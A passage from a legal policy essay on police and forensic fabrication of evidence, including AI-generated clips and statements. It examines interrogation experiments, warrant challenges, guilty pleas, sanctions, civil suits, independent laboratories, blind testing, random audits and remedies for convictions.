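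One English case shows how such a rule can help prevent a wrongful conviction. In 1993 a judge excluded George Heron's confession to murdering a seven-year-old girl, partly because detectives had misrepresented the identification evidence to him. The jury acquitted him, and thirty years later a court convicted another man, David Boyd, of the murder.

### Experiments on false evidence and false confessions

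The case for a ban depends heavily on whether false evidence makes innocent people confess. The best-known experiment is in Kassin and Kiechel's *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). They had 75 students type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key, which would supposedly crash it. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key. Half then heard another student, secretly working for the researchers, say she had seen it happen. Some students had typed slowly, so they could be surer of what they had done than those who had typed quickly. Overall, 69% signed a confession.

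Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, used a doctored video instead of a witness to accuse innocent students of stealing. Thirty students at Warwick University gambled with fake money in a computer quiz, taking money from a bank when they answered correctly and returning it when they were wrong. The researchers filmed them, then edited the film to replace a green tick on the computer screen with a red cross, so that a student who had correctly taken money seemed to be stealing it. When the students returned a few hours later, the experimenter accused all of them, showing the film to half and telling the others only that it existed. The experimenter then asked them to sign a confession, which meant losing their £6 payment.

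To find out which students really believed the accusation, the researchers had someone posing as another participant chat with each student in a waiting room and secretly recorded the conversation. They repeated the experiment with 30 new students and a less plausible accusation, that the student had wrongly taken money three times.

| Experiment | Evidence against the student | Signed a confession | Fully believed it |
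|---|---|---|---|
| Kassin and Kiechel, slow typing | None | 35% | 0% |
| Kassin and Kiechel, slow typing | False witness | 89% | 44% |
| Kassin and Kiechel, fast typing | None | 65% | 12% |
| Kassin and Kiechel, fast typing | False witness | 100% | 65% |
| Nash and Wade, one theft | Told of a video | 100% | 60% |
| Nash and Wade, one theft | Saw the video | 100% | 67% |
| Nash and Wade, three thefts | Told of a video | 93% | 13% |
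| Nash and Wade, three thefts | Saw the video | 93% | 73% |

The film made no difference to how many students signed, since nearly all of them did. It made a large difference to whether they believed the accusation when it was implausible, which supports the distinction in *Cayward*. Logan overstates the finding by citing this study as evidence that fake video affects confession itself. Each group also had only 15 students. Nash and Wade did not accuse any group without evidence, so they could not say how much of the compliance came from the video.

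People may confess more readily to hitting a key or misplacing toy money than to a crime, because nobody goes to prison for such trivial slips. Russano and colleagues (2005) tested a more serious accusation, that students had deliberately cheated on a problem. Among innocent students, 6% confessed under plain questioning, but 43% did when the interrogator both played down the offence and offered a deal. The experiment did not test false evidence, but it suggests that the rates in the table are far too high for serious crimes.

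Even a vaguer claim can produce false confessions. In a later experiment, the interrogator said only that a recording existed and that nobody had examined it yet. Half of the innocent participants confessed, according to PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights*, even though they presumably knew the recording would clear them. They may have thought that signing would end an unpleasant interview without lasting consequences.

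Fake video can also change what a witness says. Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, showed students a doctored film of another participant cheating. These students were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as students who were only told about the film or who were in a control group. In the shop robbery, a detective could show the shopkeeper the generated clip "to refresh her memory" and then delete it. She might sincerely testify that she saw the knife go up, and cross-examination would not show her to be lying.

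No experiment appears to have tested whether AI-made media can produce false confessions. The closest is a 2024 study by Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT and colleagues, in which 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited pictures had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the unaltered photographs. People may now be more likely to suspect a fake than the Warwick students were in 2008. But none of those students suggested that the film was doctored, even though three-quarters of the people Nash and Wade surveyed could already name an editing program.

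Interrogation trainers dispute that lying about evidence causes innocent people to confess. Buckley (2025), in *Why do the courts reject the premise from false confession experts*, argues that courts do not accept this claim. The law professor Christopher Slobogin thinks that suspects can often detect the lie. Courts have mostly sided with the police, but their rulings settle only whether the tactic is legal. Logan reports that 460 of 3,651 known American exonerations involved false confessions, and that police had lied about evidence in the vast majority of those cases. They cannot show how often the lie was decisive, because police usually combined it with hours of other pressure.

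False evidence may also be of little benefit to police. In the interrogations Leo studied, suspects made admissions in 83% of cases where police used false evidence and 78% where they used true evidence. Differences between the cases could easily explain that gap.

### False statements in warrant applications

American police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge decides whether to issue one after reading an officer's sworn statement, or affidavit. The suspect is not there to contradict it. Most of the federal evidence rules do not apply, as at sentencing, and the judge may read a description of a video without seeing the video itself.

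In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), police were investigating a rape and swore that they had spoken to two people at Jerome Franks's workplace about the clothes he normally wore. Franks offered to call both people to show that this was untrue, but the Delaware courts would not let him challenge the affidavit at all. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing if he makes a substantial preliminary showing of the following:

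1. A specific statement in the affidavit is false. He must normally support this with sworn or otherwise reliable statements from witnesses.
2. The officer knew that it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest or merely careless mistake is not enough.
3. Without the false statement, the affidavit would not establish probable cause, meaning a fair probability that police would find evidence in the place they wanted to search.

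At the hearing, the defendant must prove the officer's dishonesty or recklessness by a preponderance of the evidence. If he does, and the affidavit is too weak to support the warrant without the false statements, the judge excludes whatever police found.

Suppose an officer swears in a warrant affidavit that body-camera footage shows a suspect raising a knife, and police then search the suspect's flat. A neighbour's doorbell video could show that the statement was false, but it is harder to show that the officer lied if the officer believed the footage was real. *Franks* helps a little, because the Court said that police cannot cure one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a colleague who doesn't know it is false. The defendant still has to show that somebody in the force knew.

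The third requirement would probably defeat the suspect's challenge. Police also have the phone that the robber dropped, which may justify the search by itself if it is registered to the suspect. He could then lose even if he proved that the clip was forged. This is consistent with the Court's reasoning, because the warrant did not depend on the forgery, but it means an officer risks little by adding a fake to an application that is already adequate.

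If a chatbot drafting an affidavit invents a witness and the officer signs without reading it, he has not knowingly lied. The defence could argue that signing an unchecked draft is reckless now that chatbots are well known to make things up. That argument seems good, but courts often require proof that the officer had obvious reasons to doubt the particular statement.

In England and Wales, an officer applying for a warrant must tell the court about facts that weigh against it, and the High Court can quash the warrant if the officer does not. But English judges are less willing than American ones to exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

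### Guilty pleas

About 97% of people sentenced in US federal courts pleaded guilty, according to recent US Sentencing Commission figures. State figures are older and less complete, but usually show a share of about 94%. Most American convictions therefore involve no trial at which a judge could exclude fabricated evidence.

The pressure to plead guilty comes largely from the gap between the sentence offered and the likely sentence after a trial. Suppose a prosecutor offers the accused in the robbery case two years, and he would get eight if a jury convicted him. If he puts the chance of conviction at 20%, his average sentence from going to trial is 1.6 years, and he might well refuse the offer. If the raised-knife clip increases his estimate to 70%, the average rises to 5.6 years, and the offer looks good. The clip can have this effect even if he knows it is false, as long as he expects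 a jury to believe it.

A defendant may have to decide whether to plead guilty before he sees the evidence that would expose a fabrication. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), prosecutors in California offered Angela Ruiz a shorter sentence for a marijuana offence if she gave up several rights, including the right to information that would damage the credibility of government witnesses. She refused, and they withdrew the offer. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose such information before a plea agreement, because it bears on the fairness of a trial and not on whether a plea is voluntary.

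Courts disagree about whether *Ruiz* also covers evidence that the defendant is innocent. Officer Reed's instruction to a chatbot to add a scar is both impeachment evidence and evidence of innocence. A cautious prosecutor would disclose it, but others could cite *Ruiz* to justify waiting until after a plea.

Joseph Buffey's case in West Virginia shows how a guilty plea can go wrong without any forged evidence. Buffey pleaded guilty to robbing and sexually assaulting an elderly woman after his lawyer urged him to accept an offer that was about to expire. He did not know that the state had DNA results excluding him as the attacker. At the plea hearing, he described committing the crime. West Virginia's highest court let him withdraw the plea in 2015 and held that the *Brady* duty applies to plea negotiations.

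Plea hearings are a poor test of the evidence. The judge must find some factual basis for the plea, but can rely on the prosecutor's summary. In one study that Logan cites, 54% of defendants said that the court had not asked them about the evidence against them. Few defence lawyers will pay to have the evidence examined before the plea, because an examination typically costs $5,000 to $15,000 by Logan's estimate. After pleading guilty, the defendant may be unable to appeal. In a sample of 971 federal cases, nearly two-thirds of those with plea agreements included a waiver of appeal. A plea can stand even when an unlawfully obtained confession led to it, so a rule like *Cayward*'s gives little help to a suspect who confesses and then pleads guilty.

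In one encouraging exception, a federal appeals court voted two to one in 2013 to let Cortez Fisher withdraw his guilty plea in Maryland to possessing a gun. Police had found the gun with a search warrant, and the officer who obtained the warrant had lied about his informant in the affidavit. Fisher learned of the lie, and could challenge his plea, only because prosecutors had charged the officer with other crimes.

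### Recorded interviews, a ban and earlier disclosure

Recording is the best safeguard in the interrogation room. Kassin and colleagues (2025) recommend that police record every interview with a suspect in full and from a neutral angle. England already requires recording for most serious offences, and more than half of American states require it in at least some cases. Logan doubts that a recording would reveal a deepfake unless somebody could recognise it, but this seems too pessimistic because the defence can check where a clip came from without a deepfake detector. If the recording shows a detective playing a clip, the defence can ask for it and compare it with the evidence that the prosecution has disclosed. If the clip isn't among that evidence, the detective has to explain where it came from.

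That works only if police must keep and disclose everything they show suspects. After a Louisiana jury convicted Surcorey Odums of murder in 2015, he sought a new trial over a fabricated laboratory report that the defence had never received, but the trial judge refused (Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal, 2022). A detective could also play a clip in the car on the way to the station, so the duty to record has to begin with the first questioning.

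A ban would be simpler for police to follow and for judges to apply. Logan wants courts or legislatures to prohibit deepfakes in interrogations, and Brickey (2026), in *Police and AI*, urges state legislatures to prohibit all AI-made false evidence in interrogations before police start using it. A ban on all manufactured evidence would be better, because it would cover the typed reports that police have actually used and nobody would have to prove which tool made the evidence. It should also cover what police show to witnesses. Some guilty suspects would not confess under such a ban, though English police have worked under similar limits for decades. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, add that accusatory questioning itself raises the risk of false confessions, so a ban on fake exhibits would remove only part of the problem.

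For warrants, police could attach the recording or laboratory file to the application, together with its access log. Few judges reviewing an application at night would have time to study these files, but the court would hold a copy that police could not later change. A defendant who challenged the warrant under *Franks* would then know exactly what the officer had relied on.

Earlier disclosure would help defendants considering a plea more than any other reform. *Ruiz* sets only the constitutional minimum, and states can require more. New York's discovery law, in force since 2020, generally requires prosecutors to disclose their evidence at least seven days before a plea offer to an indicted defendant expires. That is enough time to notice that the original file is missing, but not to examine a camera or retest a swab. In serious cases the offer should stay open until the defence has received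 the original recording or the laboratory's full data and had a reasonable time to test it. A waiver of appeal should never cover evidence that the state fabricated, because the defendant could not have known what he was giving up.

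## Punishment, civil liability and independent checks

Disclosure and evidence rules have little effect on an officer who expects to get away with breaking them. Criminologists and economists often model the expected punishment for an offence as the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an officer who files an AI-generated clip as evidence has a 1 in 200 chance of getting caught and would then serve ten years. The expected punishment is about 18 days in prison, and he may accept that risk to convict a man he believes is guilty.

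In this model, doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of discovery, since either raises the expected penalty to about 37 days. Real offenders seem to respond differently. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in 2013 and found good evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime, but little evidence that lengthening already long sentences does. Most of that research concerns ordinary crimes, not police misconduct. But an officer also has a career and a pension to lose, so even a short sentence would be a heavy penalty if he thought it likely.

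### How often officials face discipline

*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley et al., 2021) has the best figures on what happens to American officials who produce false evidence. It covers the first 2,400 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, which lists people whom officials cleared after conviction because of new evidence. Official misconduct contributed to 54% of the convictions. Officials hid evidence that favoured the defendant in 44% of cases and fabricated evidence in about 10%, mostly by planting drugs or guns, falsifying forensic results or inventing confessions.

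*Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023), a Florida court filing by a researcher at the Registry, attaches the full study, which also counts how often anyone was disciplined.

| Officials | Exonerations involving their misconduct | Share of those with any discipline | Who was punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | 30% | 4% | Two convicted of crimes, three disbarred |
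| Police | 35% | 19% | At least 30 officers convicted of crimes |
| Forensic analysts | 3% | 47% | 13 analysts, six of whom accounted for 80% of the cases |

These percentages probably miss some discipline, because police forces often keep disciplinary records secret. But they also include cases in which the official was punished for a general pattern of behaviour or for conduct in a different case, and these make up 70% of the cases with discipline. More importantly, the study covers only cases in which the misconduct had already been proved and the defendant cleared. An officer deciding whether to fabricate evidence also has to consider the much larger chance that nobody will ever find out.

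Punishment also comes late. In a later Registry report attached to the same filing, the average time from conviction to exoneration was 11.6 years.

Employers may reward misconduct. Joyce Gilchrist, a chemist at the Oklahoma City police laboratory, won an early promotion and an award as civilian police employee of the year. Colleagues in the field had warned police and prosecutors about her, but she got convictions that other analysts could not. The department fired her in 2001, after 16 years, and investigators have since linked her to dozens of cases of forensic fraud.

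Gross and colleagues think prompt, fairly mild sanctions from employers would prevent more misconduct than rare punishments years later. They did not test this, but it fits Nagin's findings. They also found that known forensic fraud had fallen by more than 90% in convictions since 2003. Some of the fall must reflect the delay in discovering cases, but they believe most of it is real. The entire fall came before generative AI made raw data easy to fake.

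### Criminal penalties

American prosecutors can seek severe penalties, at least on paper. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, but it requires a knowingly false statement under oath about something that matters to the case. Officer Reed therefore did not commit perjury by putting the invented scar in the shopkeeper's unsworn statement, but he would if he swore in court that she had mentioned it. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years. State laws against tampering with evidence cover most local cases.

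A separate federal crime applies to officials who wilfully deprive someone of a constitutional right, and it seems to cover framing a suspect. The maximum sentence is one year unless the victim is injured or the official uses or threatens to use a dangerous weapon. If two or more people conspire, the maximum is ten years.

Proving that the officer knew the item was false is harder than finding a suitable charge, because prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt and he can blame the chatbot. Local prosecutors also depend on the police for their other cases, so they may be slow to charge an officer. An outside prosecutor is a better choice. Colorado took a similar approach when the bureau that employed Missy Woods asked another state's investigators to examine her conduct.

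In England and Wales the main offence is perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove that the accused did something that tended to pervert the course of justice and intended that result. Juries have convicted police officers of it, including Lauren Evans at Southwark in December 2025. Her force dismissed her, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to review her sentence as too lenient (*R v Lauren Evans*).

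If prosecutors charge any officer over an AI-written statement, intent will probably be the main issue. The officer could say he wanted to help a frightened victim express herself, but the instructions in *Gibson* would make that hard to believe. A force can also discipline an officer without a conviction. In England, misconduct only has to be proved on the balance of probabilities, and officers dismissed for gross misconduct go on a national barred list, which stops other forces from hiring them.

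### Suing over fabricated evidence

A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people in the United States sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonough v. Smith* (2019) settled when people can sue over fabricated evidence. Edward McDonough, an elections commissioner in Troy, New York, was tried twice over forged absentee ballots. He alleged that the special prosecutor, Youel Smith, had falsified affidavits, coached witnesses to lie and arranged a questionable DNA analysis. The first trial ended without a verdict and the second in an acquittal.

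McDonough sued three days before the third anniversary of his acquittal. The lower courts ruled that the three-year time limit had started when he learned of the false evidence and lost his liberty because of it. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the time limit starts only when the prosecution ends in the defendant's favour, since otherwise defendants might have to sue their prosecutor during the criminal case.

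The rule is fair to people who win their cases, but it prevents anyone from suing over fabricated evidence while their conviction stands. It comes from *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), in which the Supreme Court wanted to stop prisoners from using civil suits to attack their convictions. Most American defendants plead guilty, so most people convicted on fabricated evidence would have to get their convictions overturned before they could sue.

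Immunity can defeat the claim even then. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976) the Supreme Court gave prosecutors complete immunity from damages for presenting the state's case, even if they knowingly use false testimony. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983) it gave police officers the same protection for what they say as witnesses. Without immunity, convicted people might routinely sue prosecutors and witnesses, and honest prosecutors and witnesses would spend years defending themselves. The Court also reasoned in *Imbler* that a dishonest prosecutor would still face criminal charges and professional discipline. The Registry's figures are strong evidence that dishonest prosecutors seldom face either.

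Immunity is narrower for fabricating evidence than for presenting it in court. In *Buckley v. Fitzsimmons* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fabricates evidence while acting as an investigator has only qualified immunity, which does not protect officials who break clearly established law. The boundary is not always clear. McDonough's malicious prosecution claim failed because of Smith's immunity, and the Court expressly left open whether that immunity would also defeat the fabrication claim. English law draws a similar line. In *Darker v Chief Constable of the West Midlands Police* (2000), the House of Lords held that police officers' immunity as witnesses does not extend to fabricating evidence during an investigation.

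The accused in the robbery case should therefore sue Reed for making the false statement, not for repeating it in court. The damages could be large. A jury awarded a man named Hicks $3 million after he alleged that Philadelphia police fabricated the evidence behind his 2002 rape conviction, for which he spent 19 years in prison. The trial judge upheld the award and was still considering a request for $8.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *$3M Verdict Upheld In Philly Wrongful Conviction Case*.

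Awards like this compensate victims, but they probably do little to deter individual officers, who rarely pay them. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studied 44 large American police departments and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered from 2006 to 2011. Their employers or insurers paid the rest. Damages might still persuade a city to supervise its police better, though cities often pay them decades after the misconduct.

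### *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*

A federal appeals court has already disposed of a claim that police used AI to alter body-camera footage, without anyone examining the footage. Newton Bryan sued Philadelphia, its police and its prosecutors without a lawyer over his 2022 arrest and 2023 prosecution. He alleged that officers threw him to the ground and used a Taser on him, and that the arresting officer then manipulated the footage with AI. He also said that the other officers' footage was altered, that dashcam footage went missing, and that the authorities refused his lawyer's requests for the original recordings.

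The trial court dismissed the suit at an initial screening, which federal courts carry out when a plaintiff cannot afford the filing fee. The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal in July 2026 in *Newton Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*. Bryan's claims about the footage and the unfair trial failed under *Heck* because his conviction stood. His claims of false arrest and excessive force did not depend on overturning the conviction, but he had brought them too late.

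Bryan may well be wrong about the AI. Publicly available video generators were crude in 2022, and convincingly altering several officers' recordings would have been difficult. His appeal also did not explain what the trial court had got wrong. But the court did not rely on the implausibility of his story when it dismissed the suit, so a person with a true story would have lost in the same way.

The dismissal allows him to refile the claims about the footage if he overturns his conviction. To overturn it, he would probably need the original recordings, which he says the authorities refused to hand over. He could normally demand them in a civil suit, but he cannot refile his claims until the conviction is overturned. His remaining option is to ask a criminal court for the recordings, but he would need some evidence of tampering.

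One solution would be to let a judge order the release of an original recording and its access log before deciding whether a civil claim can proceed. Releasing them would not contradict the conviction, and checking a file against a log takes hours. Many prisoners would ask, so some searches would be pointless.

An acquittal removes the *Heck* bar, but the plaintiff must still describe the fabrication in enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Bowie v. Hower*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania dismissed a fabrication suit that Tyree Bowie brought after he was acquitted of murdering a two-year-old. The judge ruled on the complaint and related documents, before any trial.

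### Laboratories outside the police

Criminal charges and civil suits depend on somebody discovering the fabrication, so raising the chance of discovery is likely to deter more than raising the penalties. One way to do this is to take evidence out of the control of people who want a conviction. Gross and colleagues report that experts widely agree that only independent crime laboratories can eliminate the conflict of interest. In 2014, after a series of disastrous errors and misconduct, Houston replaced its police laboratory with the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has its own board. The change took 12 years and a lot of money.

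Making forensic laboratories independent of the police is probably worthwhile, but it is not enough. The state's public health department ran the Hinton laboratory for nearly all of Annie Dookhan's time there, and nobody has shown that police asked her to invent results. She seems to have wanted to look productive. Independence removes one motive for fabrication and makes it easier for managers to resist pressure from detectives, but laboratories still need a way to catch analysts who fabricate results for their own reasons.

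### Blind tests in Houston

Accredited laboratories regularly test their analysts, but the analysts know when they are taking a test and can take extra care. The Houston Forensic Science Center began adding fake cases to its ordinary work in September 2015, starting with toxicology. Its quality staff prepare samples whose correct results they know and submit them as though they came from real investigations. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), analysts in five sections no longer knew whether they were handling real evidence or a test.

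Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples, and its analysts recognised only 51 as tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 of these samples, and analysts correctly reported all 89 that contained no alcohol as negative. Firearms examiners reached 570 conclusions in 51 blind cases, with no unsatisfactory results. However, they called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though a definite answer existed.

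These programmes mainly measure honest error. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* recommends them as a source of the error rates that judges are supposed to consider when assessing expert evidence. Blind testing would also quickly catch an analyst who invents results in bulk. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's drug samples are blind tests and a quarter of those contain only harmless powder. An analyst who reports 500 samples a month as illegal drugs without testing them would file two or three provably false reports each month.

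Blind tests would probably not catch the analyst in the laboratory case, because she invents a result for one swab to convict one suspect and tests everything else honestly, including the blind samples. Somebody has to check the real case to catch her.

### The Texas Forensic Science Commission

Texas has a permanent body that can investigate such a case, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which the state legislature created in 2005. Its nine members are mostly scientists, with one prosecutor and one defence lawyer. Anyone can complain to it about a laboratory, and laboratories must report their own serious problems. The commission also accredits crime laboratories and licenses forensic analysts, so it can revoke an analyst's licence without waiting for a criminal trial.

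That power is close to the prompt sanction by employers that Gross and colleagues recommend, but it does not depend on an employer who might prefer to avoid embarrassment. The internal inquiries into Zain and Woods had that weakness.

The commission does not decide whether anyone is guilty, however, and its reports are not admissible in court, so a defendant must still prove the fabrication there. It also depends largely on complaints and self-reports, and a careful fabricator gives nobody a reason to file either. The state's accreditation requirement appears to exempt the examination of digital evidence, so the commission would do less about a false recording than about a false DNA profile.

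### Random audits

A random audit can be done without anyone suspecting wrongdoing. Suppose an outside team randomly chooses 5% of a police force's completed cases and checks the evidence in each against its source. An officer cannot know in advance which cases the team will choose.

If the auditors recognise every fake they examine, an officer with one fabricated case has a 5% chance of being caught. An officer with 20 such cases has a 64% chance, because the probability that the auditors miss all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If they recognise only half of the fakes they examine, the risk per case falls to 2.5%, and the total risk for the officer with 20 cases falls to 40%.

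| Fabricated cases | Chance of getting caught if audits find every fake they examine | Chance if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

The last column assumes that auditors' success in recognising fabrications varies by chance from case to case, but it may instead depend on the officer. If half of all fabricators are careful enough that no audit ever exposes them, and auditors always recognise the work of the others, the average chance of catching an officer with 20 cases is 32%.

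Audits would therefore work well against habitual fabricators, such as Zain or Woods, but badly against an officer who fabricates evidence once in an important case. Even so, a 5% chance is ten times the 1 in 200 in the earlier example. With a ten-year sentence, it raises the expected prison time from 18 days to six months.

The auditors could improve their chances of catching fabrication by checking some kinds of cases more often than others. If they checked 30% of the cases in which a conviction rested mainly on one item from one officer or analyst, a person who fabricated such an item would face a 30% risk of an audit on the first attempt. The auditors could make up for the extra work by checking fewer minor cases with plenty of independent evidence.

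How much an audit finds depends on what the auditors check. In the statement case, they would listen to the recorded interview and call the shopkeeper to ask what she remembers about the robber's face. In the recording case, they would get the original video from the company that stores it and check the raised knife against other officers' footage and the dispatch log. In the laboratory case, they would send what is left of the swab to a different laboratory. Auditors who read only the force's paperwork would miss nearly everything, like the supervisor who checked Dookhan's paperwork without retesting any samples.

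The expense seems manageable. A force with 40,000 cases a year would need 2,000 audits, which at five hours each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Retesting would cost more. In England and Wales, the police inspectorate already reads samples of case files to see how well forces deal with crime, and it could check some of the evidence at the same time.

### Protecting people who report colleagues

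The laboratory scandals showed that a person who works beside a fabricator can see things that no auditor can. If the fabricator uses AI, a coworker might see a chatbot open on his screen. But she may lose her job if she reports him.

The US Constitution gives little protection to a public employee who reports fabricated evidence as part of her job. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, concluded in 2000 that a police affidavit for a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. The office went ahead with the prosecution, and he said that his superiors punished him by reassigning him and denying him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that the First Amendment does not protect statements public employees make as part of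 their official duties.

The majority reasonably worried about turning every office disagreement into a constitutional case. But checking evidence is part of many prosecutors' and analysts' duties, so the people best placed to spot a fake may be the least protected. State laws fill some of the gap, but they vary widely. Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law has covered police officers since 2004, and English officers must also report colleagues' improper conduct.

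Legal protection for whistleblowers after retaliation is slow and may matter less than who receives the report. Zain's subordinates complained to his superiors, who investigated one of the complainants. Reports should go to an outside body that must tell prosecutors, who would then have to consider whether to disclose them to the defence. Some colleagues may report out of spite, so the outside body should check the evidence before anyone reopens convictions.

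### When the prosecution loses its case

Courts can also overturn the conviction instead of punishing the officer. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959) the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they knowingly use false testimony or leave it uncorrected. It applied that rule to a death penalty case in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed, who had beaten a hotel owner to death, testified that Richard Glossip had hired him to do it. Sneed also falsely told the jury that he had never seen a psychiatrist, and the prosecutor did not correct him although her notes suggested she knew the statement was false. Oklahoma's attorney general agreed that this was wrong, and the Court ordered a new trial.

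The test is easier for a defendant to meet than the one in *Brady*. He is entitled to a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the false testimony affected the verdict. In practice, the prosecution must ordinarily prove beyond reasonable doubt that the testimony made no difference. However, *Napue* depends on what the state knew, and American courts disagree about whether Reed's knowledge that the clip is fake counts against the state when the prosecutor is unaware of it.

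A new trial is a limited penalty because the state can try again. Angela Reaney, a defence lawyer, notes that Oklahoma chose to retry Glossip for murder without seeking the death penalty. A court could instead end the prosecution for good, as the judge in *Mendones* ended the case of private plaintiffs who filed a deepfake. That dismissal penalised the people who had offered the fake. But if a judge dismisses a robbery charge because Reed forged a clip, Reed loses very little, while the shopkeeper loses any chance of seeing a guilty robber convicted.

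In *R v FGD*, the case of the AI-coached complainant, the Court of Appeal chose a retrial over ending the prosecution. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to prohibited coaching* reports that the court also gave other witnesses a clear warning. The state had done nothing wrong in *FGD*, so the argument for stopping a trial is stronger when the police forged evidence. English judges can also halt a prosecution if continuing it would damage public confidence in the courts, even if a fair trial is still possible.

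Judges should probably start by excluding the fabricated item and everything the police obtained with it. The prosecution should then have to show that the officer who fabricated the item did not handle the remaining evidence. If enough evidence is left, a new jury can hear the case. Dismissal makes sense when prosecutors knew about the forgery or when the fabrication has made a fair trial impossible, for instance because the shopkeeper now sincerely remembers a scar she never saw. Excluding the item alone would be too weak in those cases, because the state would lose only something it should never have had.

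A proven fabrication also casts doubt on the officer's other cases. For minor offences, throwing out all of them is often the best answer, as the Massachusetts drug cases suggest. Weinstock Paredes describes Zachary Wester, a sheriff's deputy in Jackson County, Florida, who planted drugs during traffic stops. Nearly 90 defendants had their convictions vacated in 2018, after an assistant state attorney looked into public defenders' doubts about his arrests. Vacating the convictions harmed few crime victims, because these were mostly drug cases.

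The Derbyshire review is much harder, because it includes rape convictions. Overturning them all would free some guilty men, and women who had told the truth would learn that a detective's misconduct had undone their cases. Checking them one by one means calling those women again while any innocent prisoners have to wait. The review should start with people still in prison whose convictions depended on a statement the detective wrote, and compare each statement with the recorded interview before anyone contacts the complainant. That comparison might be enough in many cases.

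Delay can be worse than either approach. Detective Sergeant Derek Ridgewell of the British Transport Police led teams that arrested young black men in London in the 1970s. He went to prison for theft in 1980, but nobody systematically reviewed his earlier cases. Beginning with *R v Simmons* in 2018, the Court of Appeal quashed a series of convictions because of growing evidence about his integrity, including concerns that he had fabricated evidence. The prosecution did not oppose several of these appeals, but by then the convictions were more than 40 years old. A force that finds one fabricated item should have to list every case the officer responsible worked on and send the list to prosecutors and defence lawyers within weeks.
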